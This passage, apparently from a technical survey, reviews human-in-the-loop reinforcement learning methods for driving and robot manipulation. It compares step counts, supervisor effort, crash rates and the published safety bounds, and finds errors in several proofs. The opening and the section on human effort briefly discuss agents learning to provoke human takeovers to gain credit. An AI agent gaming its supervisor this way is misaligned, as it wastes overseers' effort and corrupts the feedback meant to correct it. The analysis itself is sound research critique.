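Under HABC, the robot gets no credit if the person completes the task, which removes the direct gain from provoking a takeover. HABC doesn't punish the mistake that led to the takeover either, so the robot has to learn what to do instead from the person's correction and from its own successful attempts.

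The robots' success rates on three two-armed tasks, such as putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it up, rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%. These figures are for the best checkpoints after several rounds of practice, with 50 trials for each. Fang and colleagues didn't test HABC with ordinary credit assignment and everything else unchanged, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from dividing the attempts this way. They also warn that the method needs accurate records of when each takeover began and ended.

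Those records show when the person took control, which may be some time after the robot went wrong. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tries to locate the mistake. Its method, PACT, first trains a model on human demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. After an attempt with a takeover, this model identifies the stretch of poor behaviour around the takeover. PACT then uses the person's action and the robot's action at the takeover to correct the TD targets throughout that stretch, weighting each step's correction according to the step's position.

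For the car near the edge of the road, a correction like this could lower the value of driving toward the edge, even if the person reacted late. But PACT would need a progress model for driving and demonstrations to train it on. Both robot methods also learn from task outcomes, which PVP and HACO don't use.

HABC's rule would be easier to copy, since the software already records who is driving. PVP could stop TD learning at the start of each takeover, so that the agent's driving just before it no longer received credit for the rescue. But TD learning across that point also carries the person's corrections back to the agent's earlier driving. PVP did far worse without TD learning, so cutting it off at every takeover could do more harm than the occasional near miss.

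## How much driving and human effort does training take?

An agent that provokes takeovers wastes its supervisor's time, which is the main cost of learning from a person. Researchers usually report this cost in simulator steps, but three quantities matter:

- the total number of steps, whoever is driving;
- the number of steps under human control;
- the time the person spends watching, including the stretches when they do nothing.

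A method can reduce the total amount of driving without reducing human effort, or the reverse. At ten steps a second, a person has to drive for 50 minutes to record 30,000 steps for behaviour cloning. The main PVP experiment in MetaDrive ran for 40,000 steps, or about 67 minutes. The supervisor drove for 24 of those minutes, about half as long as for behaviour cloning, but had to pay attention for longer. SAC used a million steps in the same comparison and needed no supervisor.

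These are the main results with human supervisors:

| Experiment | Total steps | Human steps | Supervision time | Test success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EGPO, one map | 15,000 | A small part | 25 to 50 minutes | 0.90 |
| HACO, MetaDrive | 30,000 | 8,316 | 50 minutes | 0.83 |
| HACO, CARLA | 8,000 | Not reported | 10 minutes | 0.35 |
| PVP, MetaDrive with keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | About an hour | 0.857 |
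| PVP, CARLA | 24,000 | 6,600 | 40 minutes | 0.73 |
| PVP, Grand Theft Auto V | 20,000 | 1,200 | 16 minutes | Not reported |

The times for EGPO and for PVP in CARLA are calculated from the step counts. EGPO's time is a range because the paper gives 11 hours for 200,000 steps, or about five steps a second, while the later experiments ran at ten steps a second.

### EGPO's trial with a person

In the EGPO paper, Peng and colleagues tested a human guardian on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the agent reached its destination in 90% of test drives. SAC with a Lagrangian crash limit needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, and the PPO version had reached only 60% after 200,000. Peng and colleagues also trained a behaviour-cloning agent on 15,000 recorded steps of the person's own driving, but it never reached its destination.

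The paper gives the success rate as 0.90 ± 0.30. If each successful drive counts as 1 and each failure as 0, a success rate of 90% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The ±0.30 therefore describes the variation between drives, and the result probably comes from one training run. The trial also used only one map, so we can't tell whether the agent could drive elsewhere. It was still a good reason to try human supervision on a larger scale, which HACO did a year later.

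### HACO against a million steps of SAC

Li and colleagues ran HACO three times in MetaDrive. The person controlled an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 14 minutes of driving in a 50-minute session. The agents had a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.04 in test drives. SAC, with crash penalties in its reward, reached 0.82 ± 0.18 after a million steps, or 28 hours of simulated driving.

HACO therefore matched SAC with about 3% of the steps, and its results varied less between runs. SAC still collected more reward per drive, 387 to 349, partly because HACO's agents drove cautiously. Li and colleagues think the agents learned this from supervisors who slowed down to get out of trouble.

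The ratio of 33 depends on the success rate chosen as the target. In the EGPO experiments, which used a similar setup, SAC had already reached a success rate of 0.68 after about 200,000 steps. Because SAC made most of its progress early, a comparison at a lower success rate might have given a much smaller ratio.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* reports a similar result for HACO from another group. Three runs with practised supervisors reached 0.82 ± 0.06, using 9,210 human steps out of 30,000 and about an hour of training. SAC reached 0.65 after a million steps and 38 hours, which is worse than in the original HACO paper. This is the best evidence that HACO's result can be reproduced, although HACO scored far lower when its developers later reran it for the PVP paper.

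The CARLA comparison is weaker. HACO used 8,000 steps and PPO 500,000 to reach the same success rate of 0.35 in a town they hadn't seen, so both agents failed on about two drives in three. PPO is also a weak baseline for comparing step counts, because it is on-policy and can't keep reusing old data. Li and colleagues didn't report a CARLA result for SAC.

### PVP in four environments

Peng and colleagues trained PVP agents in MetaDrive with a keyboard to a success rate of 0.857 ± 0.04. HACO's success rate in its own paper was 0.83, which is within that range, and it used fewer steps and less human driving. PVP clearly outperforms HACO only in experiments where the same researchers ran both.

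In CARLA, PVP reached a success rate of 0.73 after 24,000 steps, while PPO and TD3 were at zero after a million. PPO's result is odd because it reached 0.35 in the HACO paper with half as many steps. The HACO test was also harder, since the PVP paper tested its agents in the same town where they trained. The two papers used different rewards, which may explain the difference. A million steps was also probably far too few for PPO, given that Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million, so its zero is weak evidence about what an agent can learn from a reward.

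Training in *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA V), a video game that Peng and colleagues adapted for driving experiments, required the least human driving. The game runs at 30 steps a second, so the 1,200 human steps took 40 seconds, though the person still had to pay attention for the whole 16 minutes. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform about as well. The task was small, with two training scenes and one test scene, and performance was measured by the share of the route completed.

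In MiniGrid, PVP learned to cross two rooms and open the door between them, while DQN failed. The number of human steps is a poor measure of effort here, because the supervisor presses a key at every step, even to approve the agent's choice. The comparison with DQN may be flawed. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, so DQN has to reach it by chance before it can learn anything. But the published settings list a probability of random actions that starts at 0 and ends at 0.05. Unless this is a misprint, DQN had very little chance to explore.

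On the project's website, Peng and colleagues describe PVP as a tenfold improvement in learning efficiency. Their figures show a 25-fold improvement over SAC in MetaDrive and a 15-fold improvement over TD3 in GTA V. These ratios compare total steps, but PVP requires more supervision time than SAC or TD3.

### Imitation and takeover methods

Comparisons with other methods that use human data are more informative, because every method has access to a person's knowledge. The table combines four experiments: HACO's in MetaDrive (2022), PVP's in MetaDrive and CARLA (2023), and a MetaDrive comparison by Cai and colleagues (2025) that stopped the takeover methods at 10,000 steps. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by human steps and total steps in thousands.

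| Method | MetaDrive, 2022 | MetaDrive, 2023 | CARLA, 2023 | MetaDrive, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.01 (36) | 0.07 (30) | 0.20 (5) | 0.00 (20) |
| GAIL | 0.13 (36) | 0.00 (30 of 2,000) | – | 0.14 (20) |
| HG-DAgger | 0.04 (over 30 of 50) | 0.05 (39.0 of 51) | 0.47 (6.8 of 24) | – |
| IWR | 0.64 (over 30 of 50) | 0.47 (35.8 of 45) | 0.60 (5.7 of 24) | 0.23 (5.2 of 10) |
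| HACO | 0.83 (8.3 of 30) | 0.14 (19.2 of 40) | 0.40 (4.8 of 24) | 0.11 (6.3 of 10) |
| PVP | – | 0.86 (14.6 of 40) | 0.73 (6.6 of 24) | 0.46 (4.9 of 10) |

Behaviour cloning failed surprisingly badly in MetaDrive. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, the cloned agent travelled only 8 metres on average, although it had learned from a driver who reached every destination. In the EGPO experiments, cloning had succeeded 57% of the time after training on 250,000 steps of a program's driving. A person drives less regularly than a program, and there was much less human driving to learn from, so some gap was to be expected. A dedicated, well-tuned implementation might also have done better. According to the instructions for the published code, decisionforce's *HACO*, users run behaviour cloning by changing a setting in the script for CQL.

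Unlike HACO and PVP, HG-DAgger and IWR first clone a recorded dataset of human driving. Li and colleagues found that 10,000 or 20,000 steps were too few to teach basic driving, so they used 30,000, which meant the person drove for 50 minutes before the agent began to practise. The agent then drove under supervision for four rounds of 5,000 steps, learning from the new takeovers after each round.

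This procedure gives HG-DAgger and IWR far more human data than HACO, which starts with none, and that makes HACO's higher score more impressive. But it also puts them at a disadvantage, because HACO updates its policy throughout the session, while their agents can repeat the same mistake for 5,000 steps, or about eight minutes, before learning from the correction. The takeover data is also diluted by 30,000 steps of ordinary driving. IWR gives takeovers extra weight, which probably explains why it did so much better than HG-DAgger.

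The warm-up also makes these methods appear to need more human data than they do. The totals in the PVP paper suggest that Peng and colleagues kept the 30,000 recorded steps. If so, IWR's supervisor took over for 5,800 of the 15,000 practice steps, or 39%, compared with 37% for PVP's supervisor. Nearly all of the reported difference in human data would then have come from the recordings.

PVP's lead is much smaller when the methods train on similar amounts of data. In CARLA, IWR used the same 24,000 steps as PVP and slightly less human driving, and its success rate was 0.60 compared with PVP's 0.73. If each agent drove 15 test routes, as the scores suggest, PVP succeeded on two more than IWR. PVP also completed more of each route on average, 92% compared with 69%, so it was probably the better driver.

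The 2025 comparison gives firmer support. At 10,000 steps, PVP had twice IWR's success rate with slightly less human driving, and the gap of 0.23 is much larger than the spreads of 0.08 and 0.10. But ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method in which the agent triggers the takeovers, matched PVP's success rate of 0.45 with only 3,200 human steps. Cai and colleagues' method did better than both. PVP's proxy values seem to make better use of takeovers than IWR's weighted copying, but imitation methods as a group were competitive.

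### How many runs and people

Experiments with human supervision take a lot of effort to repeat, and some methods were run more often than others. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times and the reward-based methods five times, but HG-DAgger and IWR only once. One person supervised each experiment. The table in the PVP paper also lists the human-supervised baselines as single runs, with no measure of spread.

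Peng and colleagues recruited five college students for the PVP study, all with driving licences and video game experience. Before the experiments, each student practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives or games in every environment with every device. The students used the methods in random order, which is a strength because they would have had the most practice with PVP if it had always come last. The step counts don't include the practice sessions, so a team training one agent would need to add that time to the hour of supervision.

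Tests with five similar people can't show how the results would vary across drivers in general. In later work by members of the same group, Cai and colleagues describe human trials as slow and highly variable, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives the same reason for using trained policies in place of people. But experiments with trained policies can't show how tiring or error-prone the work would be for a person.

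### Choosing the best checkpoint

The PVP scores come from each agent's best checkpoint, a copy saved during training. How much choosing the best checkpoint raises a score depends on how many checkpoints there are and how many test drives each one gets.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.80, and each drives 50 test routes. The best of the ten will score about 0.88 on average, by luck alone. With 15 routes each, it will score about 0.94. Picking the best checkpoint inflates the score more when the test is small or the agent's performance varies more between checkpoints. This doesn't necessarily favour PVP, because a million-step run may produce more checkpoints to choose from. But it makes the absolute success rates too high, and differences of a few points shouldn't count for much.

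There is a simple remedy, which is to choose the checkpoint on one set of generated scenes and report its score on another.

The researchers also weakened the reward-free claim a little by using records of which drives succeeded to choose which agent to keep, even though training doesn't use that information. Someone training a real car would have to collect it through unsupervised test drives or accept the final agent.

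### Borrowed scores and unequal tuning

The PVP paper's MetaDrive results for SAC, PPO and the safe-RL methods match those in the HACO paper to the last digit, including the spreads, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and add no new evidence. The only new reward-based result is for TD3, which has a success rate of 0.70.

The EGPO paper reports a success rate of 0.21 ± 0.29 and a return of 194.06 ± 108.86 for constrained policy optimization (CPO), another safe-RL method, and describes runs of roughly 200,000 steps on 100 training scenes. The HACO and PVP papers report exactly the same numbers for a million steps on 50 scenes, and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* repeats them. At least one of these descriptions can't fit the runs that produced the numbers. The main conclusions don't depend on CPO, which was never a serious competitor, but the matching results in four papers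 aren't evidence of four separate measurements.

Tuning is harder to judge. The researchers developed HACO and PVP on these tasks and could have adjusted them over many trial sessions that the reported hour doesn't include. The papers don't describe a comparable search for the best settings for each of the methods they compare against. The PVP paper compares PVP with HACO, whose low score there may partly reflect the changed settings.

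### What a fair test would hold constant

Compared with SAC, PVP both removes the reward and adds a person who already knows how to drive. The person supplies thousands of correct actions and keeps the car on the road, so the agent sees later parts of the route long before it could reach them alone. An agent with this help should learn faster whether or not it also receives a reward. The reduction in steps therefore shows that a supervisor is useful, but not that a reward is unnecessary.

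To test the second claim, researchers would need to give both agents the same supervision and change only the reward:

| | No reward | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No supervisor | Nothing to learn from | SAC, PPO, TD3 |
| Supervisor | HACO, PVP | The missing comparison |

PVP with a reward belongs in the last cell, but its two single runs are too few to settle the question. A method designed for rewards, such as SAC or TD3, would be a stronger competitor if its buffer included the person's takeovers. Li and colleagues trained CQL on 36,000 steps of human driving with rewards, and it reached only 0.11. However, CQL learned only from the recordings and did not drive during training.

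The closest thing to a fair test used EGPO's guardian program. The agent scored only a few points lower without the reward, and it still did clearly better than SAC, which had a reward but no guardian. This suggests that most of the gain in efficiency comes from having a supervisor, and that removing the reward does little harm when there is one.

Repeating the comparison with people would require several supervisors, each training every version in random order. Each version would need the same number of steps and the same tuning time. Takeovers would still differ between versions, because a person reacts to what each agent does. The researchers could keep either the minutes of supervision or the number of human steps the same across versions, but probably not both.

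The answer may also depend on whether driving steps or human hours matter more. In a simulator, a million extra steps take some electricity and a day or two of waiting, so SAC could be the better choice for anyone who already has a good reward. In a real car, a million steps would mean 28 hours of driving by an agent that starts out unable to steer, and an hour of supervision would be well worth it to avoid that. SAC also takes more human time than the zero hours it appears to need, because someone had to write MetaDrive's reward formula, and none of these papers reports how long that took.

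## How safe are training and the finished driver?

Preventing crashes was one of the original reasons for putting a supervisor in the car, and the researchers make strong safety claims. On their project page, Li and colleagues credit HACO with a "safety guarantee", and Peng and colleagues describe PVP as "ensuring the training-time safety". A supervisor can protect the car during training by stopping the agent's mistakes. No supervisor intervenes during testing, so the car's safety then depends on what the agent has learned.

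Most of the evidence is a count of safety violations in MetaDrive. The simulator adds one for every collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle, however hard the impact. Leaving the road seems to count as well, since the EGPO agent that always drove off the road had exactly one violation per drive. A collision doesn't end the drive, so a car can hit several cones and still reach its destination.

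### Crashes during training

The first four rows below come from the HACO experiments by Li and colleagues, and the others from the PVP experiments by Peng and colleagues.

| Driver during training | Steps | Violations | Violations per thousand steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian crash limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 |
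| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 |
| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 |
| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 |
| Person driving alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 |

SAC had 92 times as many crashes in training as HACO, but it also trained for 33 times as many steps, so its crash rate per step was 2.8 times as high. TD3 had 23 times as many crashes as PVP over 25 times as many steps, so PVP crashed slightly more often per step. Shorter training explains most of HACO's advantage in total crashes and all of PVP's.

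Peng and colleagues report the total because it reflects how many dangers the supervisor is exposed to. Someone who had to sit in the car until the agent could drive would go through 77 crashes with PVP and about 1,740 with TD3, despite TD3's low rate per step. The total is the better measure of the danger involved in producing one trained driver, but the rate is more useful for judging how well the supervisor protects the car from minute to minute.

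The rate is also a flawed comparison because averaging over a million steps hides the dangerous start. Suppose TD3 had 10 violations per thousand steps in its first 40,000 steps and 1.4 per thousand after that. Its average would still be about 1.7, but it would have crashed 400 times in those first 40,000 steps, compared with 77 times for PVP. SAC's published settings also delay learning until step 10,000, so an untrained policy drives for a third as many steps as HACO's whole session.

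Judging by the test results, SAC probably becomes much safer late in training. SAC agents averaged 8.68 violations per test drive after about 200,000 steps in the EGPO experiments, and 0.73 after a million steps in the HACO experiments. The training scenes differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The small trial with a human guardian that Peng and colleagues ran for EGPO gives the fairest comparison of violation rates, because its reward-based run was shorter than those in the other comparisons and used the same map as the supervised run. The supervised agent had about 6 violations in 15,000 steps, or 0.4 per thousand. SAC with a Lagrangian limit had about 453 in 185,000 steps, or 2.4 per thousand. The supervisor seems to have cut the rate to a sixth, though that figure probably comes from only one supervised run.

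Some of these totals are estimates. HG-DAgger's total for its single run in the HACO experiments is 38.35 violations, but a count from one run would be a whole number. Li and colleagues may have multiplied an average per drive by the number of drives. This matters little when comparing 30 with 2,768, but differences of a few violations between the supervised methods aren't meaningful.

Even the best totals would be unacceptable on a road. PVP had 77 violations in 67 minutes, more than one a minute, and HACO had 30 in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. The scenes were hard, since the person driving alone crashed about every 77 seconds. Nobody was in danger, which may also have made everyone less careful.

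A version of PVP that also used the simulator's reward did better, with 30 violations in 40,000 steps in a single run. The reward-free runs averaged 77 and varied by only about 9. MetaDrive's reward has a collision term, so the agent may have learned from crashes that the supervisor failed to prevent. The supervisor may also have been more alert in that run.

### Crashes without a supervisor

For the finished driver, the numbers favour the takeover methods much less. These are the average violations per test drive, with the spread where the researchers repeated the runs:

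| Driver | HACO experiments | PVP experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| TD3 | – | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian limit | 0.72 ± 0.49 | Same figures |
| SAC | 0.73 ± 1.18 | Same figures |
| HACO | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 1.65 |
| PVP | – | 0.90 ± 0.15 |
| IWR | 3.39 | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 2.38 | 1.98 |

PVP crashed less than IWR and HG-DAgger, the imitation methods that also learned from takeovers. HACO also crashed less than both in its original experiments, but when Peng and colleagues reran it, it crashed slightly more often than IWR. HACO's figure of 0.79 is indistinguishable from the 0.72 for SAC with a Lagrangian limit. PVP crashed nearly twice as often as TD3, a gap well outside the spread between runs.

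Shorter drives explain only a little of the gap in violations. TD3 reached fewer destinations than PVP, so its drives may have ended before it could crash again. But it collected about 90% as much reward per drive, and most of the reward is for distance. Over the same distance as PVP, TD3 would have had about 0.52 violations, still far fewer than PVP's 0.90.

An agent can therefore reach 86% of its destinations and still average 0.90 crashes per drive. If crashes were independent, 41% of its drives would be free of crashes, compared with 63% for TD3 and 68% for the person. The true shares are probably higher, since a car that hits one cone in a row is likely to hit the next. Judging from the reward, the routes were only about a third of a kilometre long, so even the person averaged more than one crash per kilometre. These figures are useful for ranking methods within MetaDrive, but they don't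 predict crash rates on real roads.

TD3 plausibly has the advantage because it lost reward whenever it crashed and had a million steps to learn from that. PVP learns about danger only from takeovers, and when the supervisor prevents a crash, the agent doesn't find out what would have happened. The labels also don't record severity, so an action that would have hit a lorry gets the same −1 as one that the person merely disliked.

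The comparison in CARLA looks better for HACO. It had 11.84 violations in the unfamiliar town, while PPO had about seven times as many (80.84) with the same success rate. Numbers this high probably don't count separate crashes, but the difference is still large. PPO is a weak baseline, though, as it was in the comparison of step counts.

Each method can also be compared with and without its supervisor. The person's 39 violations, at 0.39 per drive, imply about 100 drives of 300 steps. If the agents took 300 to 450 steps per drive, HACO had 0.3 to 0.45 violations per drive during training, and its finished agent had 0.79 driving alone. PVP had 0.6 to 0.9 during training and 0.90 alone. HACO's agent thus had more violations per drive after training than during it, even though the training figure includes its clumsy first minutes.

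### PVP's bound on bad actions

All four papers include a theorem about safety during training. PVP's came last but is the easiest to follow. Peng and colleagues call an action undesired if it violates the person's intentions, which could mean a crash or something milder. Two numbers describe how well the person supervises:

- ε, the action error, is the probability that the person's own action is undesired.
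- κ, the missed-takeover rate, is the probability that the agent's action is undesired and the person doesn't intervene.

If ψ is the takeover rate, the theorem is

S ≤ (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

S is the expected number of undesired actions while the agent and the person share the driving, with later actions discounted. S is largest when every action is undesired, which gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this maximum is 100, so an upper bound above 100 is useless.

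Suppose the person misses a bad action on 1% of steps, makes a mistake on 2% of the steps they drive, and drives 37% of the time, as in the keyboard experiment. Then κ + εψ = 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37 = 0.0174, and S is at most 1.74. Without discounting, the bound is about 17 undesired actions per thousand steps, or about 700 in a session of 40,000 steps.

Every undesired action in training is either one of the agent's that the person let through or one of the person's own, and the proof just adds the two. The theorem doesn't establish whether κ is small, which a safety engineer would most want to know.

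When driving alone, the person crashed on 0.13% of steps. At that rate, the 14,600 steps that the person drove during PVP's training would account for roughly 19 of the 77 crashes, and the other 58 would be missed or late takeovers. The person's share could be larger, because takeovers happen at the most dangerous moments, when people presumably crash more than usual.

The same problem affects the theorem. Peng and colleagues define ε as an average over all the states that the car visits in shared driving, but the product εψ requires an average over takeover states alone. Suppose the person's action would be wrong in 2% of all states, and the person takes over in every one of them. The person then adds errors on 2% of all steps, while εψ gives only 0.74% (2% of 37%). Replacing εψ with ε repairs the bound and raises the result in the example from 1.74 to 3. Defining ε over takeover steps would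 also repair it.

The theorem also applies to one fixed agent, while training changes the agent constantly. At the start, when the agent makes far more mistakes, κ is probably much higher than its average for the session.

### Checking HACO's proof

Li and colleagues prove a more complicated bound for HACO:

V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ)

V is the expected discounted number of unsafe actions in shared driving, and K is the largest area of actions that the person would accept in any state. If steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, K can be at most 4. Here ε limits the person's error in every state, not just on average. The proof has five steps:

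1. If the person drove alone from any state s, the expected discounted number of unsafe actions, V_h(s), would be at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The difference between shared driving and the person driving alone is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of C(s, a) + γV_h(s′) − V_h(s). C is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. The sum is the extra risk of executing action a once and then letting the person drive.
3. When the person has control, this extra risk averages zero, so only the agent's accepted actions matter.
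4. For those actions, the proof limits the C part to κ and the γV_h(s′) part to γεK/(1 − γ). It drops −V_h(s), which can only reduce the total.
5. Adding the pieces gives V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + [κ + γεK/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ).

The last term of step 5 contains ε, but the next line, which is the theorem, has ε² instead. Nothing in the proof justifies the square, and the corresponding term in the EGPO proof has ε, so the square is almost certainly a mistake.

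The printed formula gives a much lower bound than the one the proof supports. With ε and κ both at 0.01 and K = 1, the printed formula gives about 3, while the supported one gives 101, which is useless because it exceeds the ceiling of 100. Lowering ε to 0.001 gives about 1.1 and 11.

Step 4 has a separate error. The agent's probability of an unsafe, accepted action is the integral of π_n(a | s)C(s, a) over the accepted actions. The proof removes π_n and keeps the integral of C, which would be valid if π_n were never above 1. But π_n is a probability density, which can be much higher than 1. If steering and acceleration each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre is about 16.

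For the same reason, the formula for κ in this theorem gives the area of unsafe actions that the person would accept, although Li and colleagues describe κ as a probability. Suppose the agent always picks evenly from a square of actions, 0.1 on each side, and a tenth of that square is unsafe but accepted. The unsafe area is 0.001, so κ = 0.001, but the agent takes an unsafe action on 10% of steps. If the person never makes an unsafe move, ε is zero and the theorem's upper bound on V is 0.1, but V would actually be 10.

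The result can be fixed by counting unsafe actions the way PVP does. If κ is the actual probability of an unsafe action that the person lets through, and the limits hold in every state, then V ≤ (κ + ε)/(1 − γ). With the earlier numbers, this bound is 2. The printed formula, including its square, is never lower than this bound, so it is true with the corrected κ, although the published proof doesn't establish it.

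This also shows that the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) was unnecessary. It enters in step 4, where the proof keeps the future risk after the agent's action but drops the nearly equal risk before it.

Any ε that must hold in every state still has one difficulty. If a car is two metres from a barrier at full speed, every action leads to a crash, so even a perfect driver has an error of 1 there. PVP avoids this by averaging over the states that the car actually visits, but this introduces the problem with takeover states.

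### The bounds for guardian programs

EGPO's theorem has no κ because a program makes the takeover decision by a known rule:

V ≤ [ε/(1 − γ)] × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

The threshold η limits the unsafe actions that the guardian accepts to an area of ε/η. With η = 0.05, K = 1 and an expert that errs with probability 0.001, the bound is 12. If the expert errs with probability 0.01, the bound rises to 120, which is then too high to exclude any outcome.

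Peng and colleagues treat the agent's density as at most 1, as in HACO's proof, but here the repair doesn't work. The rule limits the area of unsafe accepted actions but not how often the agent chooses them. An expert might brake too late one time in a thousand, just often enough for the guardian to accept late braking. An agent that learned to brake too late every time would then always pass the check. The theorem needs an extra assumption about the agent, which becomes less plausible as training makes the agent's actions more consistent.

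TS2C's Corollary 3.5 starts from returns. Xue and colleagues subtract m points from the reward for each crash (they write η for m) and let the guardian compare these combined returns. Write C for the expected discounted number of crashes and J for the return without the crash penalty, with the subscripts b and h for shared driving and the expert. Rearranging the return bound for TS2C gives

C_b ≤ C_h + (1 − β)ε/(m(1 − γ)) + (J_b − J_h)/m

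In this formula, ε is the takeover threshold in points of return, not an error rate. With the threshold of 1.2 used in the experiments, a penalty of 5 points per crash and very few takeovers, the middle term allows 24 more crashes than the expert has. If shared driving also earns 20 points more than the expert, the last term allows another 4. A pair that drives faster may crash more under this guarantee, because the guardian's decisions depend only on the combined score. Xue and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that can be adjusted through m.

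The reward described for the MetaDrive experiments has no crash penalty, so the corollary seems to cover a variant of the tested switch. TS2C had a lower training cost than EGPO in those experiments, but the corollary doesn't explain the difference.

As with returns, the TS2C paper argues that its bound on crashes is tighter than EGPO's because it grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square. Part of the difference comes from the loose step in EGPO's proof. A guardian with a known κ would have a bound of order 1/(1 − γ) regardless of what it compared when deciding whether to take over.

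### No bound for the agent alone

These theorems cover only shared driving. When the agent proposes to steer into a cone and the person takes over, the theorem for PVP counts the person's action. In a test, the car executes the agent's action instead, and none of the four papers gives an upper limit on how often that ends in a crash.

The appendix to the TS2C paper bounds the finished agent's return. Replacing reward with crashes in the same argument gives a very weak safety bound. For a deterministic agent like PVP's and a person whose actions vary continuously, it allows up to 2ψ/(1 − γ)² extra crashes after the supervisor leaves, which is 20,000 times the takeover rate at γ = 0.99. This drops below the ceiling of 100 only if the person takes over on fewer than one step in 200, but PVP's supervisor drove more than one step in three over the whole session. The bound also assumes that the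 agent is tested on the same roads with the same traffic.

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, later work by Xue, An and Yan, comes closer to a safety guarantee for the agent alone. Its method uses a second program to decide when to call the person. The paper gives a lower bound on the agent's return when it drives by itself, but the safety bound again covers the agent and person together. The main theorem also allows shared driving to fall short of the better of the two drivers by up to 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in a reward model learned from the person's preferences and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step would permit a loss of 200 points.

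## How much depends on the human's behaviour?

The safety theorems reduce the supervisor to a few fixed error rates. Real people get tired, react late and change their minds. HACO and PVP assume four things about the person supervising:

- They pay attention for the whole session.
- They take over as soon as the agent makes a mistake.
- Their driving during a takeover is worth copying.
- They judge the agent by the same standard from start to finish.

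Peng and colleagues list the first and third of these assumptions among PVP's limitations. The experiments made the assumptions easier to meet because supervisors were paid, worked for at most about an hour and then rested for at least three hours.

### Short takeovers and long ones

Li and colleagues asked supervisors to try two styles with HACO, taking over often but briefly, and taking over rarely but driving for a long stretch each time. With rare, long takeovers, the agent's success rate was 0.397, compared with 0.83 for standard HACO, and its reward per drive was 220, compared with 349. This result probably comes from a single run, but the gap is about ten times the spread between the standard runs.

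Li and colleagues point out that long takeovers make the intervention cost sparse, because HACO applies it only at the first step of each takeover. Forty takeovers of two seconds and eight takeovers of ten seconds both give the agent 800 steps of human driving, but the first set produces forty costs and the second only eight. Long takeovers also include more ordinary driving after the danger has passed, when the software still records the agent's good proposals as rejected.

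The paper doesn't report how many steps the person drove in each style, so the amount of human driving may also have differed. Nobody has run the same comparison with PVP. It has no intervention cost for long takeovers to dilute, so it could be less sensitive to them, but its labels still conflict when the agent and the person agree.

A supervisor's habits can also carry over to the agent. HACO's supervisors usually slowed the car down to rescue it, and the trained agents drove slowly and often yielded at intersections. HACO's human driving data comes only from takeovers, so it contains a lot of braking. PVP's supervisors were given broader instructions, which should have put more ordinary driving into the human buffer and may have reduced this problem.

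### Late takeovers

A late takeover might seem useful, because it shows the agent how to recover from a bad situation. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that it teaches less overall. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of expert data, which differed in how late the expert had stepped in:

| Delay | Average reward |
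| --- | --- |
| Low | 4,165 ± 194 |
| Average | 3,714 ± 310 |
| High | 3,343 ± 323 |

If the expert takes over only when the vehicle is about to hit a tree, the agent learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the path.

The expert here was a program, because the humanoid is too hard for people to control. People supervised the same study's driving tests, where delays occurred naturally. Some experts didn't react in time and others waited to see whether the agent would recover, so they sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Some of the delay was deliberate, because the researchers had asked the experts to become more tolerant as the agent improved.

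Zhu and colleagues address this by asking the expert how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that nobody could prevent. Their method uses the answers to learn which of the agent's earlier actions to avoid. On a simulated highway, the share of drives that ended in a crash or another serious failure fell from 0.85 with HG-DAgger to 0.34 with their method. At an intersection, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.40. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats most steps without a takeover as good driving, failed on every highway drive.

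PVP may be more vulnerable to delayed takeovers than HG-DAgger, which discards the agent's own driving. If the person reacts one second late, PVP stores about ten bad steps in the agent buffer without a label of −1. TD learning can then give those steps credit for the rescue. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP, unlike the earlier method COACH, doesn't explicitly account for human delay, but they didn't measure the effect.

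### A standard that shifts

The same person can choose different moments to step in when shown the same failure more than once. For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions varied by over 10 frames (a third of a second), and 13% of one operator's varied by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). In MetaDrive, these differences would be about 3 and 33 steps. Two operators are a small sample, and they might be more consistent when actually in control than when watching recordings.

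PVP's losses allow a rough calculation of what inconsistency does. Suppose the agent proposes the same action in the same state many times, and the person overrides it on a share p of those occasions. Each override gives the action a label of −1. Each time the person lets it pass, the action gets a TD target, say 0.9. If every occasion counts equally, the value settles at

Q = −p + 0.9(1 − p)

The action's learned value is 0.33 if the person overrides it 30% of the time and −0.43 if they override it 70% of the time. The network learns an average of the person's judgements, which seems reasonable.

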